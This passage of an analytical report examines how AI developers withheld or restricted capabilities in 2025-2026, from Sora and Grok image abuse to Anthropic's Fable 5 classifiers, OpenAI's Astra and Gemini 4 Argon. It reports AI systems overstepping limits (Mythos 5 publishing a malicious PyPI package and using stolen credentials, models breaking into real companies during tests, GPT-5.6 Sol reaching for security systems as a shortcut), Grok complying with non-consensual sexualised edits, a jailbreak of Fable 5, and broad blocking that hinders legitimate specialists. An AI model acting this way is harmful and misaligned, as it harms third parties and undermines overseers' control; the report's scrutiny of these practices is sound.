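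OpenAI had to change its rule for King, whereas the actor Bryan Cranston's complaint required it to enforce an existing one. That rule required consent for the use of a living person's voice and appearance, but Sora 2 had reproduced Cranston's without it. In a joint statement with Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies, reposted in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025), OpenAI expressed regret and announced that it had strengthened its safeguards.

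OpenAI later relaxed the rules for private individuals. Under *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), published on 23 March, users could animate photos of family and friends after declaring that everyone in them had consented. Videos made this way faced stricter filters than cameos and always carried a watermark when shared. But a cameo came from the person it depicted, while for these photos OpenAI had only the uploader's word that everyone had consented, and a vengeful former partner could lie.

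OpenAI announced the next day that it was closing Sora, so there was little time to see how well this worked. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, the app was due to close on 26 April and developers' access on 24 September. The reasons reported at the time were commercial. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) pointed to a shortage of computing power and to competition from Anthropic and Google, and CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app* mentioned falling popularity. The closure therefore does not appear to have been an act of restraint, although Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes growing concern about deepfakes in the months before it.

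OpenAI still has to decide what users may do with pictures of real people. Its latest image model, described in the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), preserves more of the original details when a user edits a picture. This helps someone restoring a wedding photo, but it also makes fakes more convincing. OpenAI added to the previous version's safeguards.

### The contrary case: Grok

In late December 2025, xAI made it easy to edit other people's photos with Grok, its chatbot built into the social network X. Users could ask Grok to alter a picture someone else had posted, and it published the result as a reply. Many asked it to put women into bikinis or transparent clothing. xAI could have made Grok refuse to undress people and still kept nearly all the benefits of image editing, such as being able to change a background or remove a passer-by.

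The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group took a random sample of 20,000 from some 4.6 million images, used an AI tool to help classify them, and scaled up the result. The sample is large enough to give a precise estimate of the overall share of sexualised images, about 65%. The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on roughly 100 images in the sample.

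The group's definition of "sexualised" matters more than the sampling error. It included realistic pictures of people in underwear or swimwear. The group also didn't establish which images showed real people or who had consented, so its estimate is not a count of victims. The New York Times separately arrived at a lower figure of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, among 4.4 million images posted over nine days.

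xAI first responded, on 9 January 2026, by limiting image requests on X to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could make such pictures without making the pictures any less harmful, and the British prime minister's office objected that it turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. Five days later X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid.

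The new limits failed in most of Reuters' tests. Its reporters submitted photos of themselves and colleagues to Grok and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in a second round later in January. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or very similar requests, so a working restriction was technically possible.

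Governments acted quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the British regulator Ofcom and California's attorney general opened investigations, and the European Commission began formal proceedings against X. The EU also amended its AI Act to ban "nudification" apps, which make fake nude or sexual pictures of real people. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

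### Who held back, and where the harm went

What a company sells seems to explain these decisions better than how cautious it is in general. A month after withholding Voicebox, Meta released the weights of its language model Llama 2 for anyone to download. Meta and OpenAI could do without voice cloning because they had other products, while for ElevenLabs it was a large part of the business. Grok doesn't fit this pattern, since xAI's business didn't depend on generating images that undressed people. The company had marketed Grok as less restricted than its rivals and had already offered a "spicy" setting for sexual content.

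The power of the people affected also seems to influence how developers respond. King's estate and Cranston's union got changes from OpenAI within about three weeks. The women whose photos Grok altered mostly had no agent or union, and xAI imposed its broader limits only after several governments intervened. Blind testers had Be My Eyes to negotiate for them, which probably helped them get descriptions of faces back.

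These explanations come from a handful of cases that are well known because a company announced its restraint or because something went wrong. A developer that quietly drops a feature, or releases it without a scandal, doesn't make the news. With so few cases and so many differences between the companies, nobody can tell which factor decided the outcome. The companies also supplied most of the stated reasons.

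For faces and voices, people who wanted to do harm already had tools at least as good as the ones OpenAI and Meta withheld. Nudification apps also existed long before Grok's editing feature, but the millions of images made with Grok suggest that refusing such edits would still have prevented harm. Grok was free at first, needed no separate app, and posted its pictures where the victim and the victim's acquaintances would see them. Some of its users would no doubt have found another tool, but most probably would not have.

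Restrictions on mainstream products are probably more effective against casual abuse than against organised crime, because a dedicated fraudster will look for another voice-cloning service, while someone acting on impulse may not bother. The EU ban is meant to reach the specialised apps that remain, but it had been in force for only three days by 5 December, and some app makers may operate from outside the EU.

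## Case reports: releases that held back hacking and biology skills

When companies withheld voice cloning, people could soon buy it from another vendor. The hacking and biology skills that developers withheld in 2026 were harder to find elsewhere, at least for a few months. Withholding them could therefore prevent more harm, but it also left defenders and researchers who needed them with fewer alternatives.

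The practice goes back to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam, so it first released only a small version with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although its research partners had found that readers often believed the model's text and that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. This doesn't show whether the delay prevented misuse or there was little to prevent. techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* attributes the decision to OpenAI's policy team, run by Jack Clark, while Dario Amodei led the research team that built the model. Both later co-founded Anthropic,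 which made a similar decision in 2026.

| 2026 | Model | What the developer held back | Who could use it | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The whole model | Selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers | About two months, until the public got a restricted version of its successor |
| June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Hacking, most biology and chemistry, distillation | Vetted defenders (hacking) and a few researchers (biology) | No end date |
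| September | Astra | Advanced cybersecurity work | A small group of testers | Until a wider programme for defenders |
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon | The whole model at first | Vetted cyber defenders | No date for general release at the time |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Advanced hacking and biology | Vetted defenders and life scientists | No end date |
| 30 November (announced) | Anthropic's next models | General release of some, training of another | Employees, with limits | Until classifiers improve; at least six weeks for the training |

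### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview could find thousands of unpatched flaws across every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave it only to a limited group, through Project Glasswing, and hoped to offer similar capabilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. It later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme.

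In *Dario's weird race to the top*, Bau (2026) praised the pause the day after the announcement, but expected Wall Street and the national security establishment to press Anthropic to end it quickly. Fable 5 came out about two months later. Anthropic says its safeguards had become good enough. Outside testers in a bounty programme had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief first test. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the safeguards determined the date and how much the commercial pressure did.

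Even the length of the delay is a little unclear. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months. That is longer than the time between the two announcements, so the four months may include time before April.

Defenders' head start in finding flaws was also short. Those in Project Glasswing had been working for about three months when Anthropic released Opus 5 in July. Opus 5 found flaws about as well as Mythos 5, and any user could search source code for them with it.

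With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic stopped withholding a whole model and withheld particular skills instead. The two are one underlying model at two levels of access. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request in one of three areas, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers it, and the user is told:

- **Cybersecurity.** The block covers exploit writing and the other steps of an attack, such as scouting a target and moving from one machine to the next, because models of this class can carry out several of them in a row.
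- **Biology and chemistry.** At launch the block covered most requests in both fields.
- **Distillation.** This means using a model's answers to train another model. Anthropic had found large-scale attempts to copy Claude in this way, and feared that somebody would release the copies without safeguards.

Blocking distillation also protects Anthropic from cheaper competitors, so the company would have had a reason to do it even if the copies were harmless.

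Trusted users get back only the skill they need. Anthropic first released Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners with the cyber safeguards lifted, and planned to give selected biologists a version with only the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted. Someone who stole a biologist's password would therefore not get the hacking skill as well. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests. Customers who had relied on Anthropic not storing their data could no longer do so when using these models, even if they never asked about hacking.

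### Where Anthropic draws the line in cybersecurity

Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, authorised break-in tests, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
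| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

These categories don't cover ordinary scams, cheating in games, or getting past captchas. Anthropic handles some of these with other classifiers and doesn't consider others harmful.

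Anthropic decides which category a skill belongs in mainly by comparing how much it helps attackers and defenders. Prohibited skills help attackers much more, though defenders regularly use some of them too. For example, a security team may try to copy data out of its own network to see whether anyone notices. Anthropic still blocks such requests because the possible harm is great and real attackers often do the same thing. High-risk skills help the two sides more equally, and whether a request is legitimate depends on who is asking and who authorised the work.

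Finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it are closely related skills, but this comparison gives different results for each. Suppose a company that makes scheduling software for hospitals asks a model to check its code. The model finds that an overlong patient name can overwrite part of the program's memory. The company needs to know which line is wrong and how to correct it. Every hospital that installs the correction is then safe from this flaw, even if someone else finds it later.

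An attacker who knows about the flaw still has to write a program that reliably uses it to take over a hospital's server. If the model writes that program, it gives the attacker what they lacked, while the company gains little because it could already fix the faulty line of code. Anthropic therefore wants to allow much of the work of finding flaws but block the writing of programs that exploit them.

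Penetration testers hired by hospitals lose the most when a model is blocked from writing exploits. Hospitals that install updates late remain in danger even with the block, because attackers can sometimes find a flaw by studying the patch that fixes it. Anthropic gives this risk from published patches as a reason for blocking automatic exploit generation.

Anthropic thinks finding flaws does more good than harm. It relies on a long-standing position in the security community and the US government that defenders gain more from learning about a flaw and repairing it than attackers gain from learning about it. But this position dates from a time when people searched for flaws largely by hand. If a model finds thousands of flaws in a few weeks, the software's maintainers may not repair them fast enough, and attackers could gain more than they used to.

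Anthropic also tries to block Fable 5 from finding very complex flaws that usually only top experts can identify, if other widely available models can't find them. When a rival releases a model that can find them, the same search moves from the high-risk to the low-risk category. This is sensible for a single company, but critics of marginal risk object to this kind of moving baseline.

The rule is hard to apply to a single request, because someone who asks a model to check a file doesn't yet know what flaws it contains or which other models could find them. The classification therefore has to be a guess based on clues such as the kind of program and the user's description of the task.

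This uncertainty is one reason for the safety margin. In an invented example, a classifier scores the danger of 1,000 security requests from 0 to 100, and only 20 of the requests would help an attacker. If it blocks every request that scores above 50, it stops 16 dangerous requests and 30 harmless ones. Lowering the cutoff to 20 raises those totals to 19 dangerous requests and 180 harmless ones.

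The wider margin stops three more dangerous requests and 150 more harmless ones, or 50 harmless requests for each dangerous one. It is worthwhile if the average dangerous request does more than 50 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one does to the user. The wider margin is easier to justify with fallback than with refusal, because the user loses less. Anthropic set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

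### Blocking nearly all of biology

Before Fable 5, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough, because its models had become better at practical scientific tasks and it was concerned that well-funded groups would seek help with highly risky research.

Its main example is a test with adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use to deliver their genetic material. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models did this better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for it. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. But Anthropic describes shell assembly as the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, and making a working weapon takes far more than a prediction.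 The test is a good reason to look more closely at virus design, but weaker evidence for blocking most of biology and chemistry.

Anthropic chose such a wide block because it wanted to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". The alternative was to withhold the model from everyone until narrower safeguards were ready.

Suppose that biology provides 5% of a model's benefit and narrower safeguards take ten weeks to build. Blocking biology for those ten weeks loses 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 weeks' worth of the model's total benefit, whereas delaying the whole model loses ten weeks' worth. Biologists wait ten weeks in both cases, so delaying the whole model would only make everyone else wait too.

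The comparison leaves out any harm from the rest of the model. In this example, releasing early gives other users 9.5 weeks' worth of benefit. A delay is better if it prevents harm that outweighs that benefit, which could come from attackers getting past the cyber safeguards or from the model doing damage as an agent. A delay would also have given Anthropic more time to test the safeguards in every field, not only biology.

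The other weak point is the assumption that biologists would wait equally long either way. A company that is already selling a model has less reason to hurry for the remaining 5% of the model's benefit. A 30-week block would still lose only 1.5 weeks' worth of the model's full benefit, but biologists would wait three times as long as under a general delay. Anthropic narrowed the block in August, about two months after the launch, but not enough for professional biologists.

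Anthropic's own results suggest that these researchers lost something valuable. Its protein design experts used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and nine of the 14 protein targets in one study yielded strong candidates. Other laboratories had to wait for a place in the trusted access programme before they could try the same thing.

The wide block was probably better than a longer delay for everyone. It is much harder to judge whether the block was also better than releasing Fable 5 with the old, narrow classifier, because that depends on how much the model would have helped someone build a weapon. Anthropic had reasons to worry about this but had not measured it, and a temporary block is a reasonable response to that kind of doubt.

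### Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level of its safety policy. On 7 August, when OpenAI had not confirmed this level but could not rule it out, it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring all agentic uses of the model, including during training.

By 1 September the evidence was stronger. In tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a complete attack. When the browser opened a prepared file, the attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Astra also found several flaws in an operating system and used them to give an ordinary user account full control of the system.

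OpenAI nevertheless judged its safeguards sufficient and released Astra later that month. It reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers and planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It also made the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considered higher risk, which lets it restrict those accounts more tightly without doing the same to everyone.

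OpenAI used the delay to try to stop criminals from using Astra and to stop Astra itself from doing damage without permission. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also relies on classifiers and monitoring because Astra did not refuse the other 8.5%.

OpenAI tested the model's conduct by giving it very hard hacking tasks and leaving the surrounding security systems available as a shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

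Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI admitted the limits would also keep agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work on security flaws. OpenAI also warned that its monitoring might interrupt long tasks unrelated to security. Some of the loss would therefore fall on people who never wanted the restricted skill.

Google instead gave Gemini 4 Argon to trusted cyber defenders first, on 30 September (Riley, 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*). They got it without the usual guardrails, through its Fairwind Program. Google said the model had already found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Paying developers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan were to get it next,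 but Kanchwala (2026, *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*) found no confirmed date for a general launch.

This made everyone else wait for the whole model, including people who wanted it for writing or accounting. In return, defenders could search for flaws before attackers had a public version whose safeguards they could try to get around. The head start helps most when defenders can fix the flaws they find within weeks. For equipment that hospitals or factories update once a year, a delay of a month or two makes little difference, and continued restrictions on the hacking skill matter more.

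### Fable 5.2 and the November delays

Anthropic kept the two levels of access when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Security teams and life scientists can now apply for the restricted skills through separate verification programmes. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. The safeguards therefore lowered Fable's score by only 0.7 points, though an average over many kinds of science is weak evidence of how they affect a virologist's work.

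The same results illustrate how quickly a restricted level of skill stops being exceptional. The table gives scores without the public safeguards, in percent:

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cyberattacks (CyScenarioBench) | 61.7 | 67.6 | 76.3 |
| Rediscovering known flaws | 78.3 | 81.3 | 89.6 |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 79.1 | 82.6 | 85.1 |

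Anthropic had reserved Mythos 5.1 for vetted organisations, but Opus 5.5, which it sells for everyday work, beat Mythos 5.1 on all three tests. A company that wants to keep a certain level of hacking skill from the public therefore has to restrict each cheaper model that reaches that level, as well as its most powerful one. Anthropic does require verification for advanced cyber work on Opus 5.5.

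On 30 November Amodei announced three further measures, which some news reports ran together. Both Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, and Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, present the six weeks as a delay to a release. The passage that StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes from Amodei's essay is about pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The measures were:

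- Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which pushed back some launches.
- It delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

In June, Anthropic widened a block so that it could release the model sooner. Later, it held models back because the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. These opposite decisions can be consistent, because a wide block works only if the classifier reliably recognises the subject, even when a user disguises the request. If it doesn't, widening the block inconveniences more honest users without stopping a skilled attacker, and waiting is the better choice.

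The pretraining delay gives up much more than one skill, because it postpones everything the next model could do. It was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. Securing the weights also matters for restrictions on single skills, because someone who steals the weights of Fable 5 can run it without any classifier, which gives them Mythos 5.

Amodei described the decision as proactive and cited no incident as its cause. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes his view that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

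A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and needed its computers for the later stages anyway. Another thought an employee would expose a fake pause, since Amodei had announced it so publicly. Nolan reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment and security and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models, a sacrifice that is harder to fake. But the announcement didn't hurt the company with investors. It had gone public earlier that month, and its shares rose by about 7%.

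### Withheld models inside the company

A model that the public can't use still runs inside the company, where employees test it, do research with it and sometimes switch off its safeguards to measure what it can do.

The break-ins during tests in the summer of 2026 are the clearest evidence that this can harm outsiders. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's initial findings. In one case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, while trying to win a hacking exercise. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's stolen credentials to get further into its systems.

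In another case, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into a real company's application. It stopped when it identified the target as real, but in most of Anthropic's later reruns it continued. Anthropic had built the model for research and kept it from the public, but this did not protect the company it attacked.

A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute had similar results. The institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, as was its normal practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

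The cyber safeguards were off in all these tests because the testers wanted to measure the underlying skill. Anthropic later found that Fable 5's classifiers, which it used only where customers could reach the model, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Testers can't measure the underlying skill with the classifiers on, so they need other protections, such as sealed networks and monitors that can stop a run. Anthropic has since added live monitors, which reliably caught the same behaviour in its tests.

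Developers may increasingly release models only to their own employees. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest models can be safely released, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in some internal tests. Some insiders want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, while others want the companies to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous and may be more worried than their colleagues, so we can't tell from their accounts how widespread these views are.

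Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it, and the public can still benefit from some of its work. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and anyone can read the proof. But the model could still act on its own, or someone could steal it. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Internal use also concentrates a powerful tool in a few companies, which can use it to build even stronger models.

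Anthropic plans to address part of this problem by waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei has suggested that a law should require perhaps 60 to 90 days. Two weeks is enough to run many tests, but the incident reviews took longer. Anthropic published its first account of the break-ins a week after it began looking, but did not work out until September that the models' own reasoning was partly to blame.

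### Who supplies the reasons

Nearly all the stated reasons for these decisions come from the companies that made them. A company knows more than anyone else about its own models, but it has an interest in appearing responsible and technically ahead, and saying that a model is too dangerous to release makes it appear both.

Companies can also be wrong about their own models. In July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, saying the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew much of that explanation. Mythos 5 had ignored strong evidence that its targets were real, and making the evidence clearer often didn't stop it. Anthropic conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the model wrote about its own beliefs. It deserves credit for publishing the correction, but readers had only the original explanation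 until then.

Companies may also have reasons besides safety to limit a release. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic restricted its use on subscription plans because it expected more demand than its computers could handle. A shortage of computing power gives any company a reason to start with a small group of customers. There is no evidence that a shortage decided who got Mythos Preview in April, but the release would look much the same to an outsider either way.

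Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders can check only part of this claim. They can see when a model became available and measure what the public version refuses to do, but they don't know what the company would have earned from an earlier release or whether it was ready to release the model at all.

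Better access could help outsiders check a developer's reasons for a delay. METR, an independent testing organisation, agreed to investigate Anthropic's break-ins, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and employees. Johnson reports that Anthropic has also given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. To check the reasons for a delay, such evaluators would also need to see the internal discussions about computing capacity, customers and rivals, and be free to publish what they find.

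## Deployed systems: whom the restrictions hinder and whether they hold

Once a restricted model is on sale, outsiders can test what it refuses to do. Most of the evidence concerns Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards were unusually broad, and much of it still comes from Anthropic. At launch in June 2026, the company reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

An average like this can hide a heavy burden on a few people. Suppose 1,000 people each use a model for ten sessions a week. Forty of them work in virology, toxicology or security testing, and a classifier interrupts nine of every ten of their sessions. The other 960 people have 9,600 sessions between them, and the classifier interrupts 40. In total, it interrupts 400 of the 10,000 sessions, or 4%, but the rate is 90% for the forty specialists and about 0.4% for everyone else.

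One of Fable 5's lesser-known safeguards was concentrated in this way. It made the model less useful for developing frontier language models, at first without notifying the user. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations (quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). If those organisations were of average size, the safeguard would affect at least 30% of their traffic. They are probably larger than average, so the true share may be lower. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* considered this hidden safeguard the damaging part of the launch. It also found the cyber and biology filters frustratingly sensitive, but users were at least notified when those triggered. Anthropic soon made the hidden safeguard visible too.

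Most of the interruptions seem to come from the classifiers rather than the model's own refusals. With classifiers off, Fable 5 declined only 0.01% of a set of sensitive but harmless questions Anthropic sent through its API, the interface businesses use to build on the model. The questions weren't a sample of real traffic, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. But the result suggests that Anthropic can remove many false positives by retraining a classifier, without changing the main model.

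### The August biology update

Anthropic did this for biology in August. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. The change mostly helped patients, students and health professionals with clinical questions. The classifier continued to block virology, toxicology and molecular design.

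The total number of fallbacks can therefore fall sharply without any change for specialists. If 85 of every 100 biology fallbacks had come from people asking about symptoms or homework, and 15 from virologists, the update could have removed those 85 and left all 15 of the virologists' fallbacks in place.

How much a biologist loses also depends on which model answers instead. Since late July, biology requests blocked on Fable 5 have gone to Opus 5, which performs about as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated tests of biological and chemical risk. Someone with a short question about a virus may hardly notice the switch. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 stronger at long research tasks that the model carries out alone, so a researcher who wants to delegate a whole project loses more.

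Since the two models are close, thezvi asks in *Claude Opus 5* why Fable 5 needs the broad biology block if Opus 5 can do without it. Anthropic's explanation is that Opus 5 wastes effort checking its own work and misjudges how much a task requires. thezvi replies that a competent user could correct for both with better instructions, and would be helped by Opus 5 being faster and half the price.

In August Anthropic stated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". That is hard to reconcile with selling Opus 5, which scores about as well on the same automated tests, unless nearly all the danger comes from long independent projects. thezvi's objection doesn't settle which model has the wrong safeguards, so Anthropic could respond by loosening Fable 5's or tightening Opus 5's. In September it kept Fable 5's biology safeguards for Fable 5.1.

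### How fallback changes test scores

In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model answers a flagged request. Through the API, the same flag at first produced a refusal and no answer unless the customer had set up a fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Fable 5, shows how much this matters. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports two sets of scores from the testing company Vals AI, one with Opus 4.8 answering the flagged questions and one that counted them as failures:

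| Test | Opus 4.8 answers flagged questions | Flagged questions count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The overall index barely moved, but the science score fell by almost 38 points. The classifiers must have flagged at least that share of the science questions, since Opus 4.8 answered that many of them correctly. With fallback, Fable 5 still came second on the test. A student using the app would have lost very little, but a company whose software had no fallback would have received no answer to more than a third of its questions.

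Fallback costs more on long, difficult tasks, where the gap between the models is wider. Frontier-Bench has 74 of them, many in science and engineering. Anthropic ran each task five times per model:

| Model | Calls flagged | Trials affected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 42% | 26% | 33.7% |
| Opus 5 | 5% | 4% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 37.5% |

One trial can contain many calls, which are single requests to the model. The 42% figure is correct, but nearly three quarters of Fable 5's trials ran without any interruption. The benchmark also includes computational biology, so it should trigger the classifiers more often than ordinary office work.

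Opus 4.8, which took over the flagged calls, scored 18.7% on its own. If the affected trials scored at that level, Fable 5 would have averaged about 39% on the rest, because 0.74 × 39 + 0.26 × 18.7 is about 33.7. Fallback would then have lowered its score by about five points. This estimate assumes that the affected tasks were no harder than the others, but it suggests that the safeguards explain only part of Fable 5's deficit against Opus 5.

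The share of trials affected was about 85% lower for Opus 5 than for Fable 5. That happens to match what Anthropic expected of Opus 5's cyber classifiers in general use, based on tests before release, but the benchmark figures cover all types of safety classifier. Anthropic's 85% figure for the August biology update is separate.

OpenAI warned that Astra's monitoring might interrupt unrelated work but gave no comparable rate. GPT-5.6 Sol's clean record on Frontier-Bench can't be used to estimate that rate, because Astra has stricter safeguards.

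### Security workers and the verification programmes

Security professionals complain about two kinds of blocks. Anthropic deliberately blocks some of their work, such as penetration tests and bug bounties. The classifiers are supposed to allow other work, such as incident response, and Anthropic concedes that any blocks there are likely to be false positives.

The second group has seen some improvement. Anthropic took a sample of cyber-related traffic from older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. The company kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking.

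Anthropic uses verification to address the first group. Its Cyber Verification Program gives approved businesses and researchers a version with fewer security restrictions, and existing members got this for Opus 5 on the day of its release. The Life Sciences Verification Program does something similar for biologists. Anthropic has since expanded the cyber programme, so security teams can now also apply to do advanced cyber work on Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1.

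Access has come more slowly than the first announcements implied. In June, Anthropic expected some biomedical researchers to join a trusted access programme "in the coming weeks", but in early August it was still promising to close the gap for professional biologists. The life sciences programme was in place by 1 September, twelve weeks after Fable 5's launch. On that date, the cyber programme did not yet include Mythos 5.1.

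Verification also works badly for people who don't know in advance that they will need it. thezvi understood from reports that Hugging Face had tried to respond to the summer break-in with the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and blamed it for not applying for an exemption. A large AI company could reasonably have applied, but a hospital or a small software firm may not think about exploit analysis until after an attack, when it can't wait for approval.

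Independent researchers and students probably have the hardest time, since an employer can vouch for its staff more easily than a hobbyist can prove good intentions. Outsiders can't tell how large this group is without figures for how many people apply, how long they wait and how many Anthropic turns away.

Anthropic also offers some of the benefit without giving people the skill itself. Claude Security, available to all Enterprise customers, uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a company's code and suggest patches for a person to review. The customer sees the flaws and patches but can't direct the model to attack anything. This suits a company that wants to fix its own software, but not a tester who has to demonstrate a break-in.

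### Why Fable 5 disappeared for 19 days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. On Friday 12 June, the US government applied export controls to both. Anthropic says the order required it to keep foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

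The restriction applied to people inside the country because US export law can treat giving a foreign national access to a technology as an export, even if nothing crosses a border. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's analysis, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned that this rule could also cover a company's foreign employees and any internal software that automatically sent requests to a controlled model.

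According to Anthropic, the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic complied but objected, arguing in a 12 June statement quoted in *Anthropic Fable 5 Shutdown Raises Questions About U.S. AI Oversight* that a "narrow potential jailbreak" should not be cause for recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users.

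The government's technical reasoning is much less clear. Tech Jacks Solutions' *When the Government Calls a Security Tool a Threat*, a weak source, said at the time that the reasoning was not public. The article also reported that more than 100 security professionals thought the shutdown made the country less safe.

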